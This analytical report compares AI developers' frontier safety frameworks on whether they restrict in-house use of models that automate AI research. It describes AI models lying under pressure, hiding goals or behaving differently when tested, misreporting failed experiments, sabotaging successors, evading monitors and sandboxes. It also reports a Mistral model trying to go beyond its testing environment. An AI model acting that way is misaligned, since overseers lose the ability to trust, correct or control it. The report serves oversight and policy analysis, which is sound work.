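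### Why MASK says little about research ability

Ren and colleagues distinguish a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) from its capabilities (what it can do). MASK measures a propensity, so a model could become good enough to replace xAI's whole research staff without any change in its MASK score.

In their tests of 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be much more factually accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among xAI's own models, Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, scored below Grok 4 on every test of dangerous capabilities but was much less honest. A developer can also change the score without changing the model's abilities. Grok 4's rate of 43% came from a version whose system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, told it to be honest. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, Grok 4 Fast scored 47% when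 it reasoned before answering and 63%, which is over the limit, when it didn't.

MASK is also a poor measure of loss of control. AI Lab Watch argued that the main danger is a scheming model, which would hide its real goals and try to look honest in a test. The zoo question instead measures whether a model will put its assigned role ahead of the truth. xAI acknowledged that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

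Honesty still matters. If a research agent lies under pressure, instructions that stress good results might lead it to report that a failed experiment had worked, and researchers can't supervise a system whose reports they can't trust. MASK could provide some evidence of whether a model lies under pressure. But a limit of one lie in every two questions is far too loose to establish that trust, and a low score can't rule out deliberate deception. xAI still reported MASK results a year later, in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

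### A model above the limit

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, gave the programming model a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, which was above the framework's limit. xAI released the model anyway. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible for the result, because the training had taught the model to answer any request without a clear prohibited purpose. It also argued that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns", since people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant.

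AI Lab Watch called this a violation, because xAI had stated the limit without any exception for the type of model. The framework did allow a little leeway, since xAI had written in a section on deployment decisions that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. But its example was giving a model with hacking skills to trusted defenders, and the model card didn't invoke this leeway or mention that the score was above the limit.

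xAI's reasoning for exempting programming agents from its loss of control measure is backwards for internal use, where the measure matters most for these agents. A programming agent that edits files and runs code is the kind of model most likely to do AI research inside a company, and it could do more damage there than a chatbot if it misreported its work.

### What xAI might do

No clause in the August framework halts development. The closest is an emergency measure under which xAI "may" temporarily shut down a system if running it would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. The measure could apply to a system running only in-house, but it would not stop xAI from training the model further or building its successor.

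In its February draft, xAI said it "would" take steps to stop an imminent threat, immediately notify the police and other agencies, cut off the users responsible, shut down the system, review the event afterwards and use the review to change its practices. In August, xAI changed "would" to "may" for all six emergency measures and removed the word "immediately".

The August text uses "may" 30 times and "will" 6 times. Many uses of "may" are harmless, as in "LLMs may lie", but about a dozen introduce safety measures that would need "will" to be firm commitments. These measures include using the benchmarks, publishing the results, limiting some functions to trusted customers, and the six emergency measures. The six uses of "will" commit xAI to actions including training models to refuse harmful requests, letting employees report concerns anonymously and updating the framework, but none commits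 it to withhold a model or stop training one.

xAI's framework says the company "may publish" the share of its code or pull requests (proposed code changes) that its own models generate, along with other possible measures of AI research automation. AI Lab Watch, otherwise scathing, welcomed the plan to measure internal use. The figure could give outsiders an early sign that AI had taken over much of the company's programming. But xAI set no threshold for it, so the framework would not require a response even if the share rose from 10% to 90%. xAI also reported no test of research ability for Grok 4.

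Security is the remaining protection for an in-house model. xAI claimed its security measures were enough to stop a motivated thief not backed by a state. AI Lab Watch found this implausible and noted that, a week later, Musk said an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. Code is not the same as model weights, but an outside thief could bribe or deceive an employee with the same access.

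### The test case at xAI

The August framework would require almost nothing of the model in the test case. Its two limits applied to "system deployment", which xAI did not define. If the term meant release to customers, neither limit would apply to a model used only inside the company. If it included internal use, the model would have to refuse most restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lie on fewer than half of the MASK questions, but it could still do all of the company's AI research.

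xAI might then record that the model wrote most of its code, and might publish the figure. It could go on training the model, and the framework would leave employees free to use it for any research they liked. The February draft would at least have called for safeguards before the model was in broad use inside the company, provided that xAI had not already been developing it when it wrote the draft.

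## Microsoft, Amazon and other developers, 2025–2026

Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in early 2025, around the same time as Meta. The top threshold for AI research in both is full automation, meaning that a model can carry out the whole process of building new AI models. Amazon promised not to release a model past that point without safeguards. Microsoft also promised to pause development if it found a risk it couldn't mitigate. Neither company wrote a rule on how its own staff could use such a model.

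### Amazon's threshold for automated research

Amazon named three dangers in its Frontier Model Safety Framework: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model crosses the research threshold when it can replace human researchers and fully automate "the research, development, and deployment of frontier models that will pose severe risk". Amazon's examples of severe risk are faster development of cyberattack methods and enhanced CBRN weapons.

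This definition is narrow. A model that did 95% of the research but left people to choose the projects would not have fully automated it. The resulting models must also pose a severe risk, so a system that automated the development of harmless models might not count. Amazon worries about automated research mainly because it could produce better tools for weapons and hacking. But nobody can say in advance what an automated research programme will produce, so the severe-risk condition is hard to test.

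Amazon first runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the most a model can do, then a "safeguards evaluation" to check whether the protections around it work. It tests during training as well as before deployment, so it could discover that an unfinished model had crossed the threshold. The testers would report this to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership would approve the mitigations and decide whether to launch.

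When a model crosses the threshold, Amazon's framework restricts only its launch and doesn't require a pause in training. The framework doesn't define "deploy", but its overview says that Amazon will not "publicly" deploy such a model without mitigations, and its governance rules refer to models that "may not be publicly released". It describes Amazon's safety measures as preventing people from eliciting the dangerous capability after deployment.

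Amazon must implement the safeguards before it lifts the block, and it promises to retest the model with them in place. This is stricter than Meta's first framework, which let training resume once the company had identified adequate mitigations.

Only the security part of the framework clearly applies to an in-house model. If a model crossed the threshold, Amazon would add protections against unauthorised access to its weights. Amazon already requires engineers and scientists to belong to an approved group before they can work with a model's systems or data, and to log in with a hardware token. It also monitors employees' access to sensitive resources for unusual patterns. These controls determine which employees can reach the model, but not what they may do with it. Internal use is likely at Amazon, which wrote in a report to the OECD that it "builds and uses AI technology across many of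 its businesses".

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. It does not appear to have published any later version, including one for SB 53.

### Microsoft's levels of autonomy

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) treated AI research as part of "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks without help. It set four levels.

| Level | What the model can do alone |
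|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, such as programming jobs that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Harder tasks, such as a few hours of programming, but people must step in when complex errors occur or conditions change |
| High | A range of general tasks that would take a person several days, including recovery from complex errors; or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level |
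| Critical | The whole AI research pipeline, at a fraction of the cost of human labour, which greatly accelerates research |

The High level, which has no equivalent in Amazon's framework, is the more useful threshold for internal use because a model could reach it well before it could replace a research department.

Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks for six general abilities, including software engineering and tool use. A model that does well enough gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out its full ability by training it further, connecting it to software tools or having several copies work together. If the model rates High or Critical, Microsoft must review it further and add mitigations before deployment. Microsoft then tests the model again, aiming for a rating of Medium or Low.

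High and Critical differ only in the security they require. For a High model, Microsoft would limit access to the weights mostly to its core research, safety and security teams. For a Critical model, it expected to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. Because the weights file is very large, these limits would make it slow to steal. Employees can still use a protected model through an internal service without being able to copy the weights, as customers do with a released model.

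In the strongest clause, Microsoft commits that if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices have caught up. The clause uses "will" rather than "may", has no exception for cost, and applies whether or not Microsoft plans to release the model.

Its two weaknesses are that Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient and that no level in the table triggers the pause automatically. Microsoft can also consider factors outside the model when it assigns a rating, including safeguards in the surrounding software and how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Meta's first framework made a similar allowance. This is easier to defend for weapons than for research automation, because a free model that can also do AI research doesn't slow the research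 loop inside Microsoft.

Microsoft's Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment. They receive a written case that the risk is Medium or lower and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft doesn't name the people who would order a pause in development. The framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, which is more than most developers offer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and gave seven of them 0% for the involvement of internal audit. It gave Microsoft only 25% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, because the framework mentions a similar role without describing it in detail.

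### What Microsoft changed in 2026

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026, after California, New York and the EU had set rules for frontier models. It left the pause clause and the autonomy levels unchanged but revised much of the surrounding text.

Microsoft added loss of control to the abilities it tracks, defining it as a model undermining human control, for example through deception, so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model once it is deployed. Critics of unrestricted internal use worry most about this danger. However, Microsoft set no levels for it, so no model can currently cross a threshold for loss of control. The company wrote that it was still researching how to test for the risk and how much of it to accept.

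Microsoft also changed its rules on which models to test. The 2025 version covered models that Microsoft expected to have frontier capabilities, and any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The 2026 version covers models that fall under the new laws. It also covers models, including other companies' models, that Microsoft retrains using more than a third of the computing power used for the original. When Microsoft doesn't know the original figure for another company's model, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This closes one gap, since a company can make a dangerous model by retraining someone else's. A model that Microsoft licenses and uses unchanged still seems to fall outside the retraining rule, however much research Microsoft uses it for.

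Microsoft now also screens a model after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant or agent. This should help catch new skills before staff rely on them.

Two other changes make the framework weaker for in-house models. In 2025, Microsoft promised to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months, but it now promises to repeat it when there is a material change in "the deployed model's risk profile". Suppose a model rates Medium in March, and by September its users have connected it to enough tools for it to run week-long experiments. Under the old rule, Microsoft would have had to do another full assessment by then. Under the new one, it may not re-examine an undeployed model until the next benchmark screening, which still happens every six months and could lead to a closer look.

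Microsoft also deleted a sentence about automatically monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company may well still do this, but such monitoring is one of the few safeguards in the 2025 text that would work on a research agent inside the company. Refusing harmful requests and limiting release to trusted users achieve little there. The change log lists the main revisions and covers this deletion only under "other edits".

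### The test case at Amazon and Microsoft

The model in the test case does most of its developer's AI research, works only in-house and will never be released.

A model that did most of the research at Amazon would probably not cross the threshold, which requires the model to do all of it. If the model improved until it could replace the researchers entirely, and the models it built posed a severe risk, the testers would have to inform senior leadership and Amazon would have to strengthen security. These duties would make it harder for the company to drift into full automation without its leaders noticing. Amazon could then continue to train the model and use it to build a successor. It would only be barred from releasing the model without safeguards, which it did not intend to do anyway.

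Amazon's safeguards are also a poor match for this danger. Its example of a successful mitigation is preventing "malicious actors" from reliably eliciting the capability, but in the test case Amazon's own researchers elicit it as part of their jobs.

Under Microsoft's framework, the model would almost certainly rate High, since it could hardly do most of the research without completing tasks that take a person several days. It would rate Critical only when it could automate the whole pipeline. Microsoft would have to restrict access to the weights, but the core research team would keep its access, as at Meta.

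The rest depends on whether "deployment" includes internal use. Microsoft doesn't define the term, but it refers to models "being developed, used, and deployed by Microsoft", which suggests that using a model differs from deploying it. On that reading, the mitigations required before deployment would not be required for a model that Microsoft only used internally.

On the broader reading, Microsoft would have to bring the model down to Medium before researchers could work with it. A Medium model can do a few hours of programming and needs people to correct its serious mistakes, so it could not do most of a company's research. The rule would therefore prevent the use that the test case describes. Microsoft allows safeguards around a model to influence the rating, so it could try to avoid this result by arguing that human approval of every experiment reduces the risk enough.

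The pause clause covers development under both readings, so keeping the model in-house would not exempt Microsoft from it. If Microsoft concluded that it could not control the risk, it would have to stop improving the model. Like OpenAI's first framework, the clause does not specify whether "development" includes using the model to build a successor. Microsoft's commitment is stronger than Amazon's, but Microsoft itself decides when it applies.

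### G42, NVIDIA and Cohere

None of the other three frameworks had a threshold for AI research in December 2025, when METR compared them.

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, set thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks. A model would cross the biological threshold if it enabled someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a weapon, or helped design a new weapon with much greater potential for damage. METR found conditions in G42's framework for halting both deployment and development, so G42 went further than Amazon on paper. But a model that took over G42's research would not cross either threshold unless it was also dangerous in biology or hacking. G42 called its list of dangerous abilities "initial", so it may have expected to add others.

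NVIDIA's framework covered cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination. It was the only one of the three to consider autonomy. A model's risk category depended on its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it could act. In principle, this suits internal use well, because the same model is riskier when it is allowed to run experiments than when it answers questions. But NVIDIA set no capability threshold, so although its framework mentions pausing development, no particular degree of independence required a pause.

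The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, covered malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as insecure code or illegal discrimination. It included measures to protect model weights, but of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, it was the only one with no condition for halting either deployment or development. Cohere's approach makes sense for a supplier whose customers worry mostly about ordinary failures, but it doesn't address models that speed up their own developer's research.

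METR did not compare restrictions on internal use, so its tables cannot show whether any of the three limits what employees do with a model.

### Developers without a published framework

A developer that publishes a safety framework makes some public commitments, even if the framework doesn't cover internal use. Readers can see what is missing and ask the developer to add it. If a developer hasn't published a framework, readers cannot tell whether it has any rules at all.

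METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had signed the Seoul pledge but had not published a framework by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two other signatories had published different kinds of documents. IBM's summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks separately, and Samsung's was a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

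For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence collected until 3 June 2026. The institute found no published framework at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, or at DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, Chinese developers that are not Seoul signatories. It also urged Mistral, the leading French developer, to publish a full framework.

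The table compares the developers on the four questions. A dash marks a point that METR's comparison tables do not cover.

| Developer | Threshold for AI research | What a halt covers | What ends the halt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Multi-day independent work (High); full automation (Critical) | Deployment; also development if Microsoft cannot mitigate the risk | Mitigations that meet the risk | Executive Officers or delegates on deployment; not stated for a development pause |
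| Amazon | Full automation of research that produces severely risky models | Public release | Safeguards in place and tested | Senior leadership |
| G42 | None | Deployment and development, for biological and cyber risks | — | — |
| NVIDIA | None | Development, "when necessary" | — | — |
| Cohere | None | No halt | No halt | — |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No published framework | No published framework | No published framework | No published framework |
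| Mistral | No full framework | No full framework | No full framework | No full framework |

A company may protect its in-house models without publishing a policy. The Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with some measures against threats from internal deployment, and Alibaba Cloud with having both its model and security teams work on safety. But it thought the two companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and it described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity". For their frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and xAI got only a D even though it had published a framework.

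Mistral also came last overall. It objected that the index was designed for closed models and penalised developers that let anyone download their weights, according to La Gazette France's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Its customers choose how to set up such a model and can add safety controls to suit their situation. Mistral also said it complied with the EU's AI Act. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that Mistral had ignored repeated approaches and never answered the questionnaire.

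Mistral's argument is reasonable for released models, because a developer cannot control how people use a model after they download it. However, the three Chinese companies also publish many models for download, and all of them ranked higher. The argument does not apply to internal use, because only Mistral can add safety controls before it publishes the weights.

Mistral unveiled Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and planned to make it public three weeks later, after giving cybersecurity experts and government authorities a version with fewer restrictions to test. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, said that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it (CNA, *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*). Mistral had not published a full framework, so outsiders cannot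 check what it had committed to do if it had failed to prevent this.

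## OpenAI's second framework, April 2025

OpenAI replaced its first framework on 15 April 2025, just before it released its reasoning model o3. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), made automated AI research a separate risk category and covered some systems that are never released. OpenAI promised to halt development at the top level of any category, whether or not it planned a release. At the next level down, where a model could do much of the company's research, the framework listed only protections against theft.

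### A category for AI research

The first framework treated AI research as part of model autonomy, along with a model's ability to survive and copy itself in the outside world. Version 2 separated the two and made AI self-improvement one of three Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required responses. The others are cybersecurity, and biological and chemical capabilities. Long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) and self-replication became Research Categories, which OpenAI would study without setting thresholds.

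OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Self-improvement qualified because it could accelerate AI capabilities in a way that is hard to track, with consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI did not track long-range autonomy or self-replication because it thought its threat models for them were not yet mature enough. It dropped persuasion from the framework.

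The change gave AI research more attention but removed a reason to halt. Under the first framework, a model that could support itself and replicate in the outside world was Critical. Under the second, OpenAI's listed response is to make self-replication a Tracked Category, and OpenAI would still have to write the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that autonomy was advancing too quickly to leave untracked. He noted that a model able to get its own weights past OpenAI's security would still fall under the cybersecurity category.

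### The two thresholds

OpenAI kept only the High and Critical levels, because Low and Medium had no practical role in its work. It defined High and Critical for self-improvement as follows.

| Level | Threshold |
|---|---|
| High | The model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the same researchers in 2024 |
| Critical | The model can improve itself recursively, meaning that it fully automates AI research. Either of two signs is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" |

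The High threshold concerns the total benefit to researchers, so a model could reach it without being able to do an engineer's job. Mowshowitz guessed that giving each researcher one strong assistant would make them 50% to 100% faster. He also pointed out that the choice of baseline matters a lot. Measured against 2021, the models of April 2025 would already have been close to High. Still, a fixed baseline has the advantage of not rising as researchers get used to better tools.

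*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from the same month, found the High threshold for self-improvement low enough, since models below it weren't frightening in that category. OpenAI has not been quick to declare that a model has reached the threshold. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the model the most capable agentic coding model to date but said it did not reach High on self-improvement.

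The leading indicator for Critical is based on what a model can do, and the lagging indicator on how fast the company improves its models. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that the step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

A model could take over OpenAI's research without meeting the leading indicator. Ten thousand copies of a model only as good as a competent scientist, running day and night, might together do more than the whole research staff, though no single copy would be superhuman. Unless OpenAI counted the group as one superhuman agent, it would have to wait for the lagging indicator.

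### What each threshold triggers

| Category | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release | Halt further development |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Halt further development |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | Halt further development |

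The security controls include limiting access to staff who need it, logging that access, encrypting data and having outside auditors check the protections. They make theft harder, but an authorised researcher can still use the model to help develop its successor. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described them as mostly security principles, which outsiders can't use to judge how secure the company is.

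OpenAI treats the High threshold for self-improvement as a warning that research may be starting to accelerate. By the time a model reaches it, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical threshold. This is a reasonable use for a lower threshold, but OpenAI doesn't state what progress it must have made or what happens if it hasn't.

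A general rule in section 4.2 seems to require more. Any covered system that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. Version 2 counts some internal use as deployment, since its examples of covered deployments include "significant agents deployed only internally". Read strictly, the rule could mean that a High research agent needs safeguards before employees start using it. But the specific entry for self-improvement lists only security controls, and OpenAI would probably follow that entry.

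The clause on in-house agents covers only those that are "significant" and represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". If a team gave an existing model access to the training code, the model's capabilities might not change much, but it could do far more damage. Another clause, on significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, might apply instead. If it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides.

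### Misalignment inside the company

A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI required safeguards against this at the High cyber level because a model that could get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The requirement covers "large-scale internal deployment", but OpenAI does not define "large-scale". Twenty researchers directing ten thousand agents might count as a small deployment or a very large one, depending on whether people or agents are counted.

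OpenAI can meet the requirement by establishing one or more of five claims for each plausible route to severe harm.

1. The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself.
2. Its values reliably keep it from causing harm, even in new situations.
3. It reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out.
4. People and other AI systems watch its actions and stop harmful ones.
5. It lacks the permissions or connections it would need.

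For the fourth claim, OpenAI suggests having testers train an agent to be hostile and checking whether the monitors catch it. For the fifth, it suggests testing whether a model can get past weaker versions of the real controls. Both tests are useful because neither depends on the model being well behaved.

The second and third claims are harder to establish. OpenAI would accept evidence such as attempts to provoke bad behaviour and the record of earlier models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that a scheming model could behave well in tests and take a catastrophic action only rarely. Since a single claim can be enough, OpenAI could rely on one of the weaker ones. OpenAI also does not specify what level of confidence the evidence must provide.

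A research model needs these safeguards at least as much as a hacking model does, because it could sabotage its successor without breaking into anything. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI describes misalignment as a danger in several categories but requires safeguards against it in only one. OpenAI does list a "misalignment" safeguards report as a response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any category, but as a "potential response" rather than a requirement.

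Even the cyber requirement led to a dispute. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and critics accused the company of launching it without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI answered that these apply only when the cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). The framework uses that phrase in its description of the risk, not in its list of requirements.

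OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to get past its controls. But a lack of autonomy is already the first of the five claims. OpenAI could have presented evidence for that claim in a report on the model's safeguards, and the SAG would have assessed it. If autonomy is a condition for needing safeguards at all, the company can skip both the report and the assessment.

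### Specifying safeguards and having them

At the Critical capability level, OpenAI will halt development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume development once it has described the safeguards in a document, even if it has not implemented them.

Suppose a model reaches Critical on 1 June and OpenAI stops training it. On 20 June, the company specifies that a monitoring system must review everything the model does and catch nearly all attempts at sabotage. Its engineers need until September to build the monitor and show that it works. Read literally, the framework would allow training to resume on 20 June, more than two months before the monitor is ready.

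The cybersecurity entry is looser still. It requires OpenAI only to have specified "safeguards and security controls standards", so OpenAI might describe the standards without describing any safeguards that meet them. The extra word "standards" may be a drafting slip, but it matters because OpenAI's first Critical designation of a model was in cybersecurity, as *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026.

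Other parts of the framework are stricter. Section 4.2 requires Critical systems to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development". Section 4.4 requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". A safeguard that is not yet in place does not reduce risk, so under these sections the model in the example would have to wait until September. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also used the stricter wording.

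The clauses are consistent if the halt is a fallback. In April 2025, OpenAI had described safeguards only for High models and expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The halt would apply if a model reached Critical before that update. Once a Critical standard existed, section 4.2 would require OpenAI to have the safeguards in place before continuing development. This is the most sensible reading, but it means OpenAI could avoid a halt by writing the standard and putting the safeguards in place early enough.

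It also doesn't specify what the standard requires. Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for a Critical model, and he wanted OpenAI to say so if it agreed.

### How late the halt could come

The lagging indicator requires research to run at five times its 2024 pace for "several months". The progress this allows is the speed multiplied by the time.

| Time at five times the 2024 pace | Equivalent progress at the 2024 pace | Generations, at four weeks each |
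|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | About 3 |
| 6 months | 30 months | About 6½ |

Mowshowitz also counted three generations, then raised his estimate to at least four because each new model could speed up work on the next. He imagined OpenAI starting with GPT-6 and noticing the problem at GPT-9 or GPT-10. That probably overstates the jump, since OpenAI's example of a generation is the much smaller step from o1 to o3. But even three steps of that size could take a model well past the point where the existing safeguards worked.

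*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, put the delay at roughly three years of progress, taking "several months" to mean six. The table gives two and a half years, but it leaves out the progress made while research is still accelerating. If the pace rose steadily from normal to five times normal over two months, it would average three times normal and add six months of progress, for a total of three years. The total would be higher if the pace kept rising. For example, three months at five times normal followed by three months at ten times would give 45 months of progress.

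A pace just below the threshold is a bigger problem. If research ran at four times its 2024 speed for a year, OpenAI would make four years of progress without meeting the lagging indicator. The doubling of speed in Apollo's illustration would not meet it either. The LessWrong post notes that Anthropic had used a threshold of twice the normal pace.

In OpenAI's defence, the lagging indicator is a backstop, and the leading indicator should trigger the halt sooner. OpenAI also promised to start work on safeguards when a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, and the SAG can order deeper tests of a model that may be nearing Critical. If those steps worked, OpenAI would not have to wait several months to discover that research had become five times faster.

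However, the leading indicator is a single phrase, with no test for what counts as superhuman. It is also met only once the model is better at research than the best people. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should halt before a model reaches Critical, as he had argued about the first framework. Section 4.4 partly meets this objection by requiring safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. But such a forecast does not trigger the halt, whereas the first framework required mitigations by the time a model reached that level.

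### Who measures the speed-up, and who decides

OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether research had become five times faster, using records that outsiders can't see. It would need to decide whether two improvements were equivalent, even though a new model might be much better at mathematics and no better at writing, and how much of the speed-up the model had caused. If the company had also hired more researchers and tripled its computing power in the same period, it could attribute much of the progress to those changes.

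The LessWrong post argues that the measurements may be too imprecise for this. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The upper end is about three times the lower, so a true fivefold change should still be detectable if researchers could measure it equally well. But "several months" of data would give a much less certain estimate than the years of data behind a long-term trend. The objection is therefore strongest for a threefold or fourfold speed-up, which OpenAI might not be able to distinguish from a fivefold one.

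Outside testing could help, but OpenAI promised it only when the company judges that a deployment warrants it. According to the post, self-improvement was the only Tracked Category in GPT-5.5's system card (OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests) without an external evaluator. SecureBio and a US government centre tested the model's biological abilities, and one company and two government bodies tested its hacking abilities. OpenAI may find it harder to share evidence about research speed, because the evidence could reveal its methods and plans, but auditors could examine the records in confidence.

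The SAG gets two internal reports. The Capabilities Report gives the test results, and the Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against it and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. As under the first framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

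The chief executive or delegate also appoints the SAG's chair and members, who serve one-year terms and can be reappointed. OpenAI promised in 2023 to consult the board on these appointments, but version 2 omits that promise. A member who hopes to be reappointed has a reason not to recommend a long and expensive halt. Mowshowitz summed up the arrangement as "It's Sam Altman's call", referring to the chief executive.

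### A limit based on task length

The LessWrong post proposes a threshold that others could check. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Development would stop once the horizon passed two months, about the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. An independent body would measure the horizon. With the horizon doubling every 3.5 months or so, the post estimated that this left roughly two years to prepare.

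This would fix some weaknesses in OpenAI's thresholds. Testers could measure the horizon before employees had spent months using a model, and they wouldn't need the company's research records. It would also cover a model that worked as well as a competent scientist but was not superhuman. For a model used only in-house, though, OpenAI would have to give the testers access before any release.

The two-month figure is imprecise because it could mean about 350 hours of work or 1,460 calendar hours. The first reading is more natural, since METR measures working time. But the two readings differ by a factor of about four, or two doublings, which would move the halt by seven months at 3.5 months per doubling.

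The test would also be expensive. If METR used 30 tasks and paid one person to do each, it would need five years of skilled work just to measure how long the tasks take. A model that completes half of the tasks may still be poor at choosing what to research. Another model might greatly speed up research by doing thousands of one-hour jobs without reaching a two-month horizon. A time-horizon limit would therefore work better as an additional trigger than as a replacement for measuring research speed.

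### If a rival has weaker safeguards

Section 4.3 allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

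The LessWrong post calls the clause an "escape hatch". Fortune (2025) describes it as a way for OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk" after a rival has released a similar one, and contrasts this with the company's previous limit of Medium. That contrast overstates the change, because the old limit applied to a model's score after mitigation, whereas Critical now describes what a model can do before safeguards. Under both versions, OpenAI could release a dangerous model if it judged the protections good enough.

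The clause is easier to defend for weapons than for self-improvement, as is Microsoft's allowance for models that anyone can already download. A rival's unsupervised research agent doesn't make OpenAI's safer, and the danger is greater when two companies might lose control of their systems than when one might. OpenAI should therefore rarely be able to claim that lowering its safeguards for self-improvement leaves the overall risk unchanged.

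OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival sets a weak minimum. If the rival's monitors caught 60% of sabotage attempts and OpenAI's caught 95%, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 61% and still keep the promise. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to name the rival and let a trusted third party compare the safeguards, so that two companies couldn't each blame the other.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more favourable. It welcomed the promise of public disclosure and suggested that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI may never need to use the clause, because it can easily claim to meet a standard as loose as "sufficiently minimize" without an exemption.

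### How version 2 compares with the Beta

Fortune reported that the update divided AI safety and security experts, with several praising OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. On internal use, version 2 is clearly better than the Beta in some respects. OpenAI now recognised that a model could be dangerous when only its own staff were using it and described safeguards for that situation, whereas the Beta had only one sentence on alignment.

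OpenAI also promised to judge safeguards by testing how well each one works, rather than by repeating its capability tests on the protected model. It now called the earlier method flawed. A model could pass those tests by refusing direct questions, even if a determined user could get around the refusals.

| | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical level for AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding and validating a twofold efficiency gain | Superhuman research agent, or a fivefold pace for several months |
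| Meaning of deployment | Release for external impact | Includes significant in-house agents |
| What ends the halt | Mitigations that bring the model's score down to High or below | Specified safeguards; section 4.2 also requires sufficient safeguards during development |
| Misalignment in internal use | No separate rule | Safeguards for large-scale use at the High cyber level |
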